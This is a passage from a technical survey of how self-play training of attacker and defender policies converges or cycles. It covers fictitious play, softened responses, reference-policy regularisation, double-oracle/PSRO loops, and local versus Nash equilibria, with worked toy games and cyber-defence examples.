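If a game has no deterministic equilibrium, exact best responses that start from a deterministic policy must end in a cycle. Karelas and colleagues show that a large random zero-sum game with n actions per side has about ½ ln n cycles on average, or roughly five when n is 10,000. The length of the longest cycle is typically proportional to √n. Their results also imply that about 39% of such games contain a cycle with two actions per side, like the one in matching pennies.

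It is hard to say how far this applies to real attack-and-defence problems. If we treat each deterministic policy as a single action in a table of scores, Bagunu's eavesdropper, with two choices in each of 3,360 situations, has about 10^1011 actions. A random zero-sum table of that size would almost certainly have no deterministic equilibrium, but the scores in a real game's table are far from independent, since two policies that differ only in a rare situation score almost the same. Chess also has an enormous number of policies, and it has a deterministic equilibrium, as does every finite game in which the players take turns and see everything. Pangallo and colleagues offer random games as a baseline, and say that if real competitive games rarely have cycles, that needs explaining. It is reasonable to expect cycles when neither side can see the other's move before choosing its own, but only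 an analysis of the particular game can confirm them.

### Scores that settle while policies keep changing

*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives a small zero-sum game in which many equilibria have the same score. In terms of the two gates, the defender can guard either gate or close both for a fixed penalty.

| Attacker's score | Defender guards south | Defender guards north | Defender closes both gates |
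|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes north | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Attacker strikes south | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

If the attacker strikes north with probability p, it averages p, 1 − p or 1/4, depending on what the defender does. The defender will choose the lowest of the three. Any p from 1/4 to 3/4 guarantees the attacker 1/4, and no p guarantees more, so the game value is 1/4. The defender's only equilibrium policy is to close both gates.

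Against closed gates, the attacker scores 1/4 whatever it does, so training doesn't favor any value of p. The final value may depend on the network's initial weights and on chance.

| Probability that the attacker strikes north | Score against closed gates | Lowest score the defender can force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose successive rounds return attackers with p = 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.45. The score stays at 0.25 and neither side can gain in any round, yet the attacker's policy never repeats. If a later round returns p = 0.9, the engineer would still see a score of 0.25 in the log, but the pair is no longer an equilibrium, because the defender could now guard north and cut the score to 0.10.

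Moon notes that a zero-sum game with payoffs drawn from a continuous range has a single equilibrium, but that payoffs from a discrete set, such as whole numbers, can allow many. Rewards in attack-and-defence problems are often discrete, such as one point for each successful step. Under fictitious play, the attacker's average policy in this game never settles on one value of p, which Moon proves for an attacker that starts with no history.

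Outside zero-sum games, different equilibria can also have different scores. The couple choosing between opera and football have one equilibrium in which they score 2 and 1, another in which they score 1 and 2, and a third in which both choose randomly and average only 2/3 each. Two training runs could therefore both reach an equilibrium but end with different scores.

The gate-closing game also shows that repeated best responses can miss an equilibrium policy even when it is deterministic. Closing both gates is such a policy, but it is never a best response to a deterministic attacker, because guarding the gate they strike holds the attacker to 0. If the attacker always strikes north, the next defender guards north, the next attacker strikes south, and the sequence continues as in matching pennies without the defender ever closing the gates.

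## Training rules that are proved to converge, and in what sense

Plain best responses can cycle around an equilibrium forever, even when each one is exact. Several other training rules are proved to converge. The proof may apply to the latest policy or to an average over all earlier rounds, and an engineer who deploys the wrong one loses the guarantee.

### Two learners that sometimes settled

An early experiment in network security shows what can happen without such a rule. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (Hammar and Stadler, 2020) simulated an attacker trying to reach a data server through one of two intermediate machines. On each turn, the attacker scans a machine or tries one of four kinds of attack on it, while the defender strengthens a machine against one kind of attack or improves that machine's ability to detect attacks. The winner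 earns 1 and the loser −1.

Against a fixed, hand-written defender, the attacker's win rate levelled off after about 500 training iterations, and its learned policy was deterministic. When both sides learned at once, the win rate settled after about 1,000 of the 10,000 iterations in two versions of the network with strong defences and a few weak spots. In a third version, with weak defences everywhere, the win rate oscillated with growing amplitude, even though the learners also played against past opponents from a pool.

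The third network resembles the gate game. When every machine is equally easy to break into, the attacker can take either route and the defender has to guess. Hammar and Stadler found that the policies that settled chose at random between several actions. This is consistent with an equilibrium where a predictable side would lose. But they judged convergence by the win rate and did not measure exploitability. A half-trained policy also chooses at random, so the settled runs may not have been close to an equilibrium.

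### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, each side answers the opponent's whole history instead of its latest policy:

1. Each side works out how often the opponent has chosen each action so far.
2. Each side picks a best response to those frequencies.
3. Both choices join the record, and the next round begins.

Robinson proved in the same year that in every finite zero-sum game the two averages come arbitrarily close to the set of Nash equilibria. Moon explains that this holds for any starting point and any way of breaking ties. The proof assumes exact best responses to the exact averages. Convergence also requires the game to be zero-sum or have some other helpful structure, since Shapley found a game in 1963 in which fictitious play never converges.

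Matching pennies illustrates this kind of convergence. Suppose both players start with heads and repeat their last choice when indifferent. The table shows the attacker at four moments just before it switches between heads and tails, when its average is furthest from 50%.

| Round | Attacker's choice | Rounds in a row with that choice | Share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | tails | 6 | 14% |
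| 20 | heads | 14 | 71% |
| 110 | tails | 38 | 41% |
| 10,100 | heads | 398 | 51% |

The average approaches the equilibrium, but the attacker's current policy is always either heads or tails, and it keeps each choice for longer and longer. In the plain level recursion, an attacker that stayed the same for two rounds in a row was enough to show an equilibrium. Here an attacker can stay the same for 398 rounds without being at equilibrium, since a defender that always showed heads would beat it in every one of those rounds.

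Theorists distinguish average convergence from last-iterate convergence, in which the latest policy approaches an equilibrium. Fictitious play guarantees only average convergence. To benefit from this guarantee, an engineer has to save the policies from training and draw one at random at the start of each game. Averaging the networks' weights is not a substitute, because the resulting network may not behave like a mixture of the originals.

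Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, trained several attacker-defender pairs side by side, with each learner facing whichever opponent in the group was currently hardest for it. They proved a last-iterate guarantee, meaning that the latest policies, rather than their averages, approach an approximate equilibrium. The proof requires each side's score to vary with its own policy in a suitably simple way, without separate peaks. Small payoff tables meet this condition but neural networks generally do not, and Zhong and colleagues describe the proof as a sanity check.

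### An average that never stops moving

Robinson's theorem does not establish whether the average settles on one equilibrium when there are many. In the game where the defender can close both gates, any attacker that strikes north with a probability from 1/4 to 3/4 is part of an equilibrium. While the attacker's average is inside this range, the defender's best response is to close both gates. The attacker then gets 1/4 wherever it strikes, so the same gate keeps the better record, and the attacker keeps striking it until its average leaves the range. The defender then guards that gate for a few rounds, until the other gate has the better record. The attacker switches to the other gate, and its average moves back toward the range.

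These swings take longer each time. If the average is 1/4 after n rounds, the attacker must strike north in each of the next 2n rounds to bring it to 3/4. A swing that starts after 1,000 rounds therefore takes about 2,000 rounds, and the next takes about 6,000. Moon simulated 10,000 rounds, and the average kept swinging between 1/4 and 3/4.

Moon proves that the same thing happens in a class of zero-sum games. The theorem assumes that neither player has a strictly dominated action, that one player's equilibrium policies fill a region rather than a point or a thin slice, and that each of these policies uses all of that player's actions. If that player's average policy starts outside the region, it cannot converge to any one policy, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

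Whether the average has stopped moving is therefore a poor test of when to stop training. In these games the average never settles, even after it has come close to the equilibrium set. It can also look steady while still far from an equilibrium, because one more round changes an average over n rounds by at most about 1/n. After 10,000 rounds, another hundred can move it by at most about 0.01. Moon leaves open what a player who does not know the payoffs could monitor instead.

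### Fictitious play in a later intrusion game

Three years after their first study, the same two researchers used fictitious play on a modified game in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023). The defender now has seven measures, from revoking user certificates to blocking all incoming traffic, and decides only when to take the next one. The attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to break it off. The defender uses security alerts to estimate the probability that an intrusion is under way.

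In this narrower game, if heavier alerts always point more strongly to an intrusion, the defender has a best response based on thresholds. It takes the next measure once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes a certain level. A similar result holds for the attacker. The learner therefore searches for seven numbers for the defender and fourteen for the attacker, instead of all the weights of a neural network. The assumption about alerts amounts to roughly 72 million inequalities, nearly all of which held in data from an emulated network.

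In each iteration, each side learns new thresholds against the opponent's past mixture and adds them to its own mixture. Training ends when an estimate of exploitability falls below a set limit. The researchers ran four training runs of 500 iterations each, and the curves were flat after about 100 iterations, with estimated exploitability close to zero. Neural fictitious self-play, which averages in a similar way but learns with general-purpose networks, converged much more slowly.

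The two studies used different games, policy forms and training rules, so it is hard to say how much averaging contributed. The neural version progressed more slowly, which suggests that the thresholds mattered a great deal, at least for speed. The thresholds also make the exploitability estimate more believable than usual, because as long as the assumption holds, a search among thresholds cannot miss a better policy of another kind. It can still fail to find the best thresholds.

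### Softened responses

A best response switches from one coin to the other as soon as the opponent's bias changes sign, while a softened response changes gradually. The softened response gives each action a probability proportional to exp(score/t), where t is the temperature. At a low temperature nearly all the probability goes to the best action, and at a high temperature the actions become almost equally likely.

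In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, let x be the defender's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let y be the same difference for the attacker. The defender wants the coins to match, so heads earns it y on average and tails earns it −y. Its softened response then has a bias of

(e^(y/t) − e^(−y/t)) / (e^(y/t) + e^(−y/t)) = tanh(y/t).

The attacker wants the coins to differ, which reverses the sign. One level of training therefore gives

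x′ = tanh(y/t) and y′ = −tanh(x/t).

| Level | x at t = 2 | y at t = 2 | x at t = 0.5 | y at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| 2 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.11 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Since tanh(z) is never larger in size than z, each level at a temperature t above 1 divides the bias by at least t, and both sides approach 50/50 from any start. When t is below 1, a small bias grows from level to level until tanh flattens out. At t = 0.5, the growth stops where m = tanh(2m), at about 0.96. Each side then shows one face about 98% of the time, and the levels repeat the same four-step cycle as exact best responses. As with exact best responses, the defender's training score stays constant, here at 0.92 from level 2 on.

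Training can still converge at a lower temperature if each policy moves only part of the way towards its softened response each round. At t = 0.5, moving a fifth of the way makes the policies spiral inward instead of cycling. Practical algorithms also take small steps, so they can use lower temperatures than full jumps would allow.

### What softening costs

Softening can leave a policy exploitable. This doesn't show up in matching pennies, where the equilibrium is already as random as possible, but it does in the gate game, where each side should choose its first option with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 2, the policies settle with the attacker striking north with probability 0.52 and the defender guarding south with probability 0.43. The attacker averages 0.22, close to the game value of 0.2. Although both the policies and the scores have stopped changing, a defender that always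 guarded north would hold this attacker to −0.03.

Lowering the temperature brings the settled pair closer to the Nash equilibrium, but when the temperature is below about 1.2, full jumps start to cycle in this game too. Game theorists call the settled pair a quantal response equilibrium. *EMAgnet* (2026) describes a well-known method, magnetic mirror descent, that converges to this kind of equilibrium by pulling the policy towards a uniform one as it learns. To reach a Nash equilibrium this way, the engineer has to reduce the strength of the pull towards zero during training.

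Training with small steps also has guarantees. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) cites proofs by Liu and colleagues that policy-gradient training with such a pull reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

Noise makes convergence harder in practice. A learner judges an action partly by what happens afterwards, and these estimates stay noisy at an equilibrium because both sides keep choosing at random. In single-agent training, much of this randomness fades as the policy improves. Fan and Farina averaged over the possible later actions instead of relying on the ones that occurred. In games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, this lowered it by more than 15% compared with several carefully tuned methods, including magnetic mirror descent.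 Those methods had therefore finished training measurably short of an equilibrium.

### Moving the reference policy

The uniform policy in these methods is one example of a reference policy. In general, the learner maximises its score minus t times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its policy is from the reference. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(score/t).

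A fixed reference distorts the result, as in the gate game. The engineer can instead let training settle, make the settled policy the new reference, and repeat. If another round leaves the policy unchanged, each action's probability is proportional to itself times exp(score/t), which is possible only if all the actions in use have the same score. When both sides use all their actions, equal scores are exactly the condition for a Nash equilibrium, for any t.

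In the gate game at a temperature of 2, the first reset moves the two probabilities from 0.52 and 0.43 to 0.50 and 0.37. After about twenty resets, both are within 0.01 of 0.4. Under the formula, an action whose probability has fallen almost to zero also starts the next round near zero, so it can take a long time to return.

DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego at a high level, resets its reference periodically. Other methods update the reference continuously so that it trails behind the policy. According to *EMAgnet*, earlier work on small games found that training converged faster with a trailing reference than with a gradual reduction in temperature. *EMAgnet* extends the idea to large neural networks, using a moving average of the network's weights as the reference.

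In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) measured the difference on five small games with known equilibria. Exploitability, the sum of both sides' possible gains, was 0.08 to 0.25 with fixed references that were not equilibria. When Leal started the reference at an equilibrium and reset it during training, median exploitability was 0.00005. Each of these games has many equally good equilibria, and the reference largely determined which one the learner reached. A uniform reference led to the most random equilibrium. In the game with closable gates, training with a uniform reference should therefore settle with the attacker striking north about half the time, whereas fictitious play would keep drifting.

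The guarantee still depends on the settings. With the default step size, training failed to converge in two of Leal's five games, and exploitability stayed between 0.18 and 0.33. In a third game, each run ended close to an equilibrium, but the equilibria varied widely between runs, so a single run could reach the expected one by luck. Reducing the step size to a quarter of the default solved all three problems. Leal also reports the least exploitable snapshot from each run, but an engineer could not identify that snapshot in a game too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly.

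*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) pulls the learner towards a reference policy, the running average of its own policy. Without this pull, a learner close to an equilibrium that uses all actions circles it at a constant or growing distance. Pulling each step a fraction β of the way towards the average multiplies the rotation by 1 − β, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. Savcı proves that the latest policy then converges if training starts near such an equilibrium and uses small steps. Savcı conjectures, but does not prove, that it also converges from any starting point when the pull is weak.

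Pulling the policy towards its average prevents cycles, but a strong pull also stalled learning in larger games. The policy and its average came to agree before either had reached an equilibrium, and exploitability stayed near 0.1. Without the pull, the same algorithm reduced exploitability to about 0.0000001.

A reference can also be too old. In Savcı's experiments with neural networks, a reference that lagged far behind pulled the policy back towards outdated behaviour, which made the policy easy to exploit. This happened in 10 of 40 runs when the reference was reset every 200 updates, but in no runs when it was a moving average with a steady lag of 100 updates. Both references were 100 updates old on average, but the first reached 200 just before each reset.

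### Growing a population

Fictitious play gives every past choice equal weight. The double-oracle algorithm also keeps past policies, but it calculates how to mix them. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, set out the steps for an attacker and a defender:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which each side may use only its saved policies.
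2. Find a best response for each side to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
3. Add any best response that is not yet in the saved set, and repeat.

In practice the loop stops when neither new policy gains more than a set margin ε over its side's current mixture. If the best responses are exact, no policy can then gain more than ε, so the two mixtures form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game. This guarantee applies to the final mixtures, not to the individual policies in them, which may be easy to beat.

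The game with closable gates takes four rounds, starting from an attacker that strikes north and a defender that guards north.

| Round | Attacker's saved policies | Defender's saved policies | Attacker's score in the small game | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | guard north | 0 | attacker strikes south |
| 2 | north, south | guard north | 1 | defender guards south |
| 3 | north, south | guard north, guard south | 1/2 | defender closes both gates |
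| 4 | north, south | all three | 1/4 | none |

In this game, the defender never closes both gates when trained by plain best responses, but it does under the double oracle. This is because in the double oracle's third round it trains against an attacker that strikes each gate half the time. Against that attacker, the defender loses 1/2 on average by guarding either gate, but only 1/4 by closing both.

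Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced earlier as a way to sample from a pool, follow the same loop but use reinforcement learning to find the responses and simulation to estimate the scores. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that the engineer can also choose a different mixture to train against. Weighting all the policies equally gives a form of fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the plain level recursion.

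Cyber-defence researchers have taken up this loop because their games exist only as simulators. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) applies it to Volt Typhoon, a campaign that US agencies say has compromised critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The defender in this game also loses when its countermeasures interrupt normal work, so the rewards do not sum to zero. The equilibrium policies tended to beat simple hand-written ones, which makes them useful but is weak evidence of an equilibrium, since a trained attacker might find weaknesses that simple attackers miss.

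### How many rounds the loop can take

In a finite game, an exact double oracle adds at least one policy in every round but the last. If the attacker has N possible deterministic policies and the defender has M, and the algorithm starts with one of each, it must stop within N + M − 1 rounds. This bound is too high to be useful in a large game. Bagunu's eavesdropper, for example, has about 10^1011 policies.

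In some games, a double oracle has to add almost every policy before it converges. Suppose each player picks a whole number from 1 to n. The player with the higher number wins 1 point if it is exactly one higher and half a point if it leads by more. The number n beats everything below it, but the best response to 1 is 2, the best response to 2 is 3, and so on, so a double oracle that starts at 1 takes n rounds. If a policy encodes its number in twenty yes-or-no decisions, n is over a million.

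According to Bighashdel and colleagues, Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2024 that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in partially observable games with many steps. This worst-case result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties, and many games need far fewer policies.

Each round also takes more computation than the one before. With fifty saved policies per side, the table has 2,500 pairings, and each needs many simulated games. PSRO runs therefore often end after a fixed number of rounds, and stopping at that point is not evidence that training has reached an equilibrium.

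### How a weak learner stops the loop too early

The stopping rule is reliable only if the search finds true best responses. Suppose closing both gates takes a long series of correct steps, and the defender's learner never completes it. In the third round, the learner finds nothing better than its current mixture of guarding north and guarding south. The attacker has nothing to gain, so both measured gains are zero and the loop stops. The attacker scores 1/2, although the defender could have cut that to 1/4.

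An approximate best response gives only a lower bound on what a side could gain. Bighashdel and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a pair that neither side could improve on with a given amount of computation. They also state that PSRO still converges under a weaker condition, which is that the learner has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. But then training has to continue after failures. If the learner finds an existing improvement in one attempt out of five, a loop that stops after the first failure stops wrongly 80% of the time. Requiring ten failures in a row reduces this to about 11% if the attempts are independent.

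Making the search faster can also make it weaker. To handle networks of up to 20,000 devices, Lanier and Vorobeychik let the learner consider only a few devices at each step, and a second neural network selects them. They show that if this reduces future reward by at most ε at each step, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. The stopping rule could fail to detect an improvement of that size.

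Errors in the score table can also cause a false stop, but researchers can bound their effect. If every score is within τ of its true value, an equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true one. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) tightened this bound by weighting each policy's error by how often the opponent's equilibrium mixture uses that policy. The new bounds were four to six times tighter on three test games. All such bounds cover only the policies already in the table. In the gate example, the loop would stop without ever closing the gates even if every score were exact.

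## Equilibria and local optima

A double oracle stops when neither side's learner finds an improvement, and plain training in rounds appears to have converged for the same reason. Whether a learner finds an improvement depends on which policies it searches. Most reinforcement learning algorithms repeatedly make small changes to the current policy that seem to raise the reward. A round may therefore end at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would score higher.

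### What makes an equilibrium local

Let x stand for the numbers that define the attacker's policy, such as the weights of its network, and y for those that define the defender's. Let u(x, y) be the attacker's expected score in a zero-sum game. In this notation, (x*, y*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every x and every y,

u(x, y*) ≤ u(x*, y*) ≤ u(x*, y).

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a local equilibrium by the same inequalities, but require them only for x within δ of x* and y within δ of y*, for some δ > 0, however small. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a local equilibrium, but many local equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

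A rest point is a pair at which both gradients are zero, so gradient steps no longer move either policy. It may not even be a local equilibrium. For example, if the score were x² + y², both gradients would be zero at (0, 0), but the attacker would gain by moving x slightly in either direction. The curvature of the score usually determines whether a rest point is a local equilibrium. It is one if the score curves downward in every direction of x and upward in every direction of y.

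The size of each side's network also limits which policies it can learn. At an equilibrium within a policy class, neither side can gain by switching to another policy its network can represent, but a larger network might do better.

| Stopping point | Improvements that may still exist for one side |
|---|---|
| Rest point | small or large changes |
| Local equilibrium | large changes |
| Equilibrium within a policy class | policies the network cannot represent |
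| Nash equilibrium | none |

### A game with two peaks

Suppose the attacker picks x to maximise, and the defender picks y to minimise,

max(1 − x², 2 − (x − 3)²) + y².

For the attacker, the score has peaks of 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 3, with a valley at x = 4/3 where the two curves meet. The defender's best choice is y = 0 whatever the attacker does, so the Nash equilibrium is (3, 0), with a score of 2.

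With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step multiplies y by 0.8 and moves x a fifth of the way towards the peak on its side of the valley. The table shows two attackers, each against a defender that starts at y = 0.5.

| Step | x, starting at 1 | Score | x, starting at 1.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 2.51 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 2.84 | 1.98 |
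| 20 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.00 |

Both scores rise and flatten in the same way, but the attacker that starts with the higher score ends with the lower one. At (0, 0) both sides are at rest, but the attacker could gain 1 by moving to x = 3. The defender could gain nothing, so exploitability, averaged over the two sides, is 0.5. The attacker scores more than 1 only when x exceeds 2, so (0, 0) is a local equilibrium for every δ up to 2.

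More rounds do not help if each attacker starts from the previous one's policy, because it starts at the lower peak and stays there. The averaging rules that prevent cycles do not help either, because the attacker follows the same gradient whichever defenders it faces. Restarting the attacker at a value of x above 4/3, a version of one of the usual remedies, would let it reach the higher peak. But if the attacker's network could only produce values of x between −1 and 1, (0, 0) would be an equilibrium within that policy class, and no restart would lead to a better policy.

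### When every state has its own parameters

The valley disappears if the attacker adjusts probabilities instead of x itself. Suppose it plays x = 3 with probability p and x = 0 otherwise. Against y = 0, its average payoff is 1 + p, which rises steadily from 1 to 2 as the attacker shifts probability from one peak to the other, because it never plays the low-payoff values in between.

A similar result holds for games with many steps, even though the score is then no longer a straight line in the probabilities. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria under these conditions:

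- The game has finitely many states and actions, and every player observes the state.
- The parameters are the action probabilities themselves, with a separate set for each state.
- Every state occurs with positive probability, whatever the policies.

A rest point here means a pair from which no permitted shift of probability raises a player's score to first order. The proof shows that what a player gains by switching to any other policy is at most

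C × (the largest first-order gain available),

where C is the largest factor by which the switch makes any state more frequent. If no first-order gain is left, no gain of any size is left.

A small example shows the effect of these conditions. An attacker makes two moves, using tool A or tool B for each. It scores 1 for using A twice, 2 for using B twice, and 0 for mixing them. Suppose it currently always uses A, and its policy is a table with separate probabilities for the second move after A and after B. If some games start after B has already been used, the attacker learns to use B again. Opening with B then scores 2 instead of 1, so the attacker switches to B. If the situation after B never occurs, the attacker never learns what to do in it and keeps using A.

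Now suppose a single parameter p sets the probability of using B on each of the two moves. The score is 2p² + (1 − p)², which falls from 1 at p = 0 to 2/3 at p = 1/3, then rises to 2 at p = 1. A learner that starts below 1/3 ends up always using A, as in the two-peak game. An attacker that cannot tell two situations apart must likewise use the same probabilities in both. The power-grid attacker could not see the substation voltage, so the theorem does not apply to that attacker.

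That attacker also learned with SARSA, whose policy can switch abruptly when one action's estimated value overtakes another's, so such a learner does not have to cross a valley in small steps. It stalls instead when a wrong estimate makes an action look bad and the learner stops trying it before correcting the estimate.

Even under these conditions, a large gain can remain possible when the gradient is small. For example, if a better policy would visit some state 1,000 times as often as the current policy does, the total gain could be as large as 1 even if the first-order gain is only 0.001.

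The theorem also does not establish whether gradient steps converge. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, prove that the steps converge with high probability if they start close enough to an equilibrium that meets a curvature condition. Near a deterministic equilibrium, a modified version of the method typically reaches the equilibrium after finitely many updates. The mixed equilibria of matching pennies and the gate game do not meet the curvature condition.

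### What neural networks change

A network usually computes a number for each action and turns these numbers into probabilities with softmax, the exponential formula behind the softened responses. The gradient for an action is then proportional to

(frequency of the state) × (probability of the action) × (advantage of the action),

where the advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average. An action that the policy almost never takes has almost no gradient, however good it is. As Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, point out, every deterministic policy is therefore a rest point, including very poor ones.

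A softmax policy with finite parameters can become nearly deterministic, though never fully, and then learn very slowly. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the attacker that plays x = 3 with probability p needs about 540 steps to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5, and about 5,000 steps if p starts at 0.001. For most of that time its score appears flat at 1, although a small change to its policy would improve it. Zhang and colleagues found that learners escaped such regions more reliably when a penalty kept all the probabilities away from zero. They proved this for games in which the players' interests are aligned, so their convergence rates do not apply to an attacker and a defender.

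Networks also share parameters between states, as in the example with one p for both moves, so changing the policy in one state changes it in others. Training may have to pass through worse policies to reach a better one.

In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) prove that in some games, very wide two-layer networks reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability from a random start. The two sides must take turns with their gradient steps, and the score must have no separate peaks as a function of the networks' outputs. This requires each side's own part of the score to curve strongly, upward for the side minimizing the score and downward for the side maximizing it. The part that links the two sides must be linear in each side's output.

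The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each would need a layer of about ten million units. Extra width would not help in the two-peak game, because the second peak is in the score itself. A network of any size that outputs x and learns by small gradient steps would still climb the nearer peak.

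### Rest points where one side could still gain

When both sides learn at once, gradient steps can settle at a point that is not even a local equilibrium. Jin and colleagues give the example

−x² + 5xy − y²,

where the attacker again maximises over x and the defender minimises over y. At (0, 0) the attacker is at a peak, but so is the defender, which wants the lowest score. If the attacker stays at x = 0, the defender gains by moving y in either direction. But if the attacker responds, it chooses x = 2.5y and the score becomes 5.25y², so the defender is worse off than before it moved. Simultaneous gradient steps settle at (0, 0) if the attacker's steps are larger than the defender's and both are small.

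Jin and colleagues call such a pair a local minimax point. The attacker's policy is a local best response, and the defender cannot lower the score by a small change once the attacker has made its best small reply. Formally, y* is a local minimum of

g(y) = the highest score the attacker can reach with x within ε of x*,

for every sufficiently small ε. The definition suits games in which one side commits itself and the other then responds. Every local equilibrium meets it.

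Jin and colleagues prove that, for twice-differentiable scores, the stable rest points become exactly the strict local minimax points as the ratio of the attacker's step size to the defender's grows without limit. The result assumes very small steps and excludes degenerate points, where the score has no curvature in some direction of x. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) finds that gradient algorithms often fail near degenerate points.

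Training in rounds would not stop at (0, 0) in this example. With the attacker frozen at x = 0, the slightest noise would move the defender away from 0, and it would keep improving. A pair that is stable when both sides learn together may therefore become unstable when an engineer freezes one side, so freezing is an easy test for this kind of false equilibrium.

The strongest defence may not be a rest point. Suppose the attacker chooses x to raise the score and the defender chooses y to lower it. If the score is 0.2xy − cos x, with x between −2π and 2π, the defender does best at y = 0, where the attacks x = π and x = −π both score 1. Against either attack alone, the defender would gain by moving y away from 0, but the other attack would then score more than 1. A game may also have no local equilibrium. If the score is sin(x + y), every rest point is a maximum in both x and y or a minimum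 in both, so one side can always gain by moving.

In games that are not zero-sum, gradient learning can also miss good equilibria. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) proves that simultaneous gradient steps avoid some local equilibria of such games from almost every starting point. In simulations of a standard family of control games, policy-gradient learners avoided even the global Nash equilibrium in many cases. In zero-sum games, sufficiently small gradient steps that start near a strict local equilibrium converge to it. This guarantee does not cover attack-and-defence problems with separate rewards for the two sides, such as the power grid.

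### Attractors that contain no rest point

Learners can also converge to a cycle. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study a game with the score

xy + ε(x²/2 − x⁴/4),

where ε is small. The only rest point is (0, 0). Under very small gradient steps, the squared distance from it, r² = x² + y², changes at a rate of 2ε(x² − x⁴). Over one turn around a circle, x² averages r²/2 and x⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. Small circles therefore grow, large ones shrink, and the policies settle into a loop where r² = 4/3. The score swings between about −0.67 and 0.67 on each turn, but a log that averages over whole turns would show a plateau near zero.

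Hsieh and colleagues prove that learners that start near such an attractor converge to it with high probability. The proof assumes that the step sizes shrink gradually towards zero and that the gradient errors are well behaved. It covers simultaneous and alternating steps and several methods that look one step ahead to prevent cycling, but not methods that find a full best response each round.

Averaging is not a safe remedy here. In one simulation by Hsieh and colleagues, the average of the path settled at a point where the gradients were not zero. The guarantee for fictitious play does not apply because it requires a score that is linear in each side's mixture. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether large networks reach such attractors in practice.

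### Gradient methods that reason through levels

Level-k gradient methods build anticipation into each update. From the current pair (x, y), with step size η, they compute

x_k = x + η × (slope of u in x, at x and y_(k−1))

y_k = y − η × (slope of u in y, at x_(k−1) and y),

starting from x_0 = x and y_0 = y. After K such calculations, the learner moves to (x_K, y_K) and begins again. K = 1 is the ordinary simultaneous gradient step.

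With a score of xy, whose equilibrium is (0, 0), the ordinary step spirals outward. At a step size of η = 0.5, the distance from the equilibrium grows by 12% per update. With K = 2, the distance shrinks by 10% per update, and this reduction approaches 11% as K grows. In *Recursive Reasoning in Minimax Games*, Liu and Pavel (2022) prove that the limiting method converges from any starting point when the score is a product like this one, and in quadratic games where each side's own curvature has the right sign. For other zero-sum games, they prove only that it converges to a rest point if it starts close enough to one, the step size is small enough, and the interaction between the sides is strong relative to their own curvature.

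K-Level Policy Gradient, which Reddi and colleagues published in 2025, extends this method to any number of players with separate rewards. For n players, its convergence guarantee requires a step size below 1/(L(n − 1)), where L measures how strongly one player's gradient depends on the others' parameters, along with further conditions on the curvature at the rest point. The guarantee applies only when training starts in some neighbourhood of that point, and the theorem does not give the neighbourhood's size.

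Reddi and colleagues call the point of convergence a local Nash equilibrium, but in their theorem the term covers any point where each player's gradient is zero. This condition is weaker than the one Jin and colleagues use. For example, with a score of x² + 10xy and a step size of 0.05, two levels of reasoning bring the policies to (0, 0), where the attacker could still gain by moving x in either direction if the defender did not move.

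These methods prevent some cycles, but they don't stop an attacker from getting stuck at a lower peak. In the two-peak game, the attacker's slope does not depend on y, so anticipating the defender does not change the attacker's updates. An attacker that starts at x = 1 ends at the lower peak for every K.

### Whether a local equilibrium is good enough

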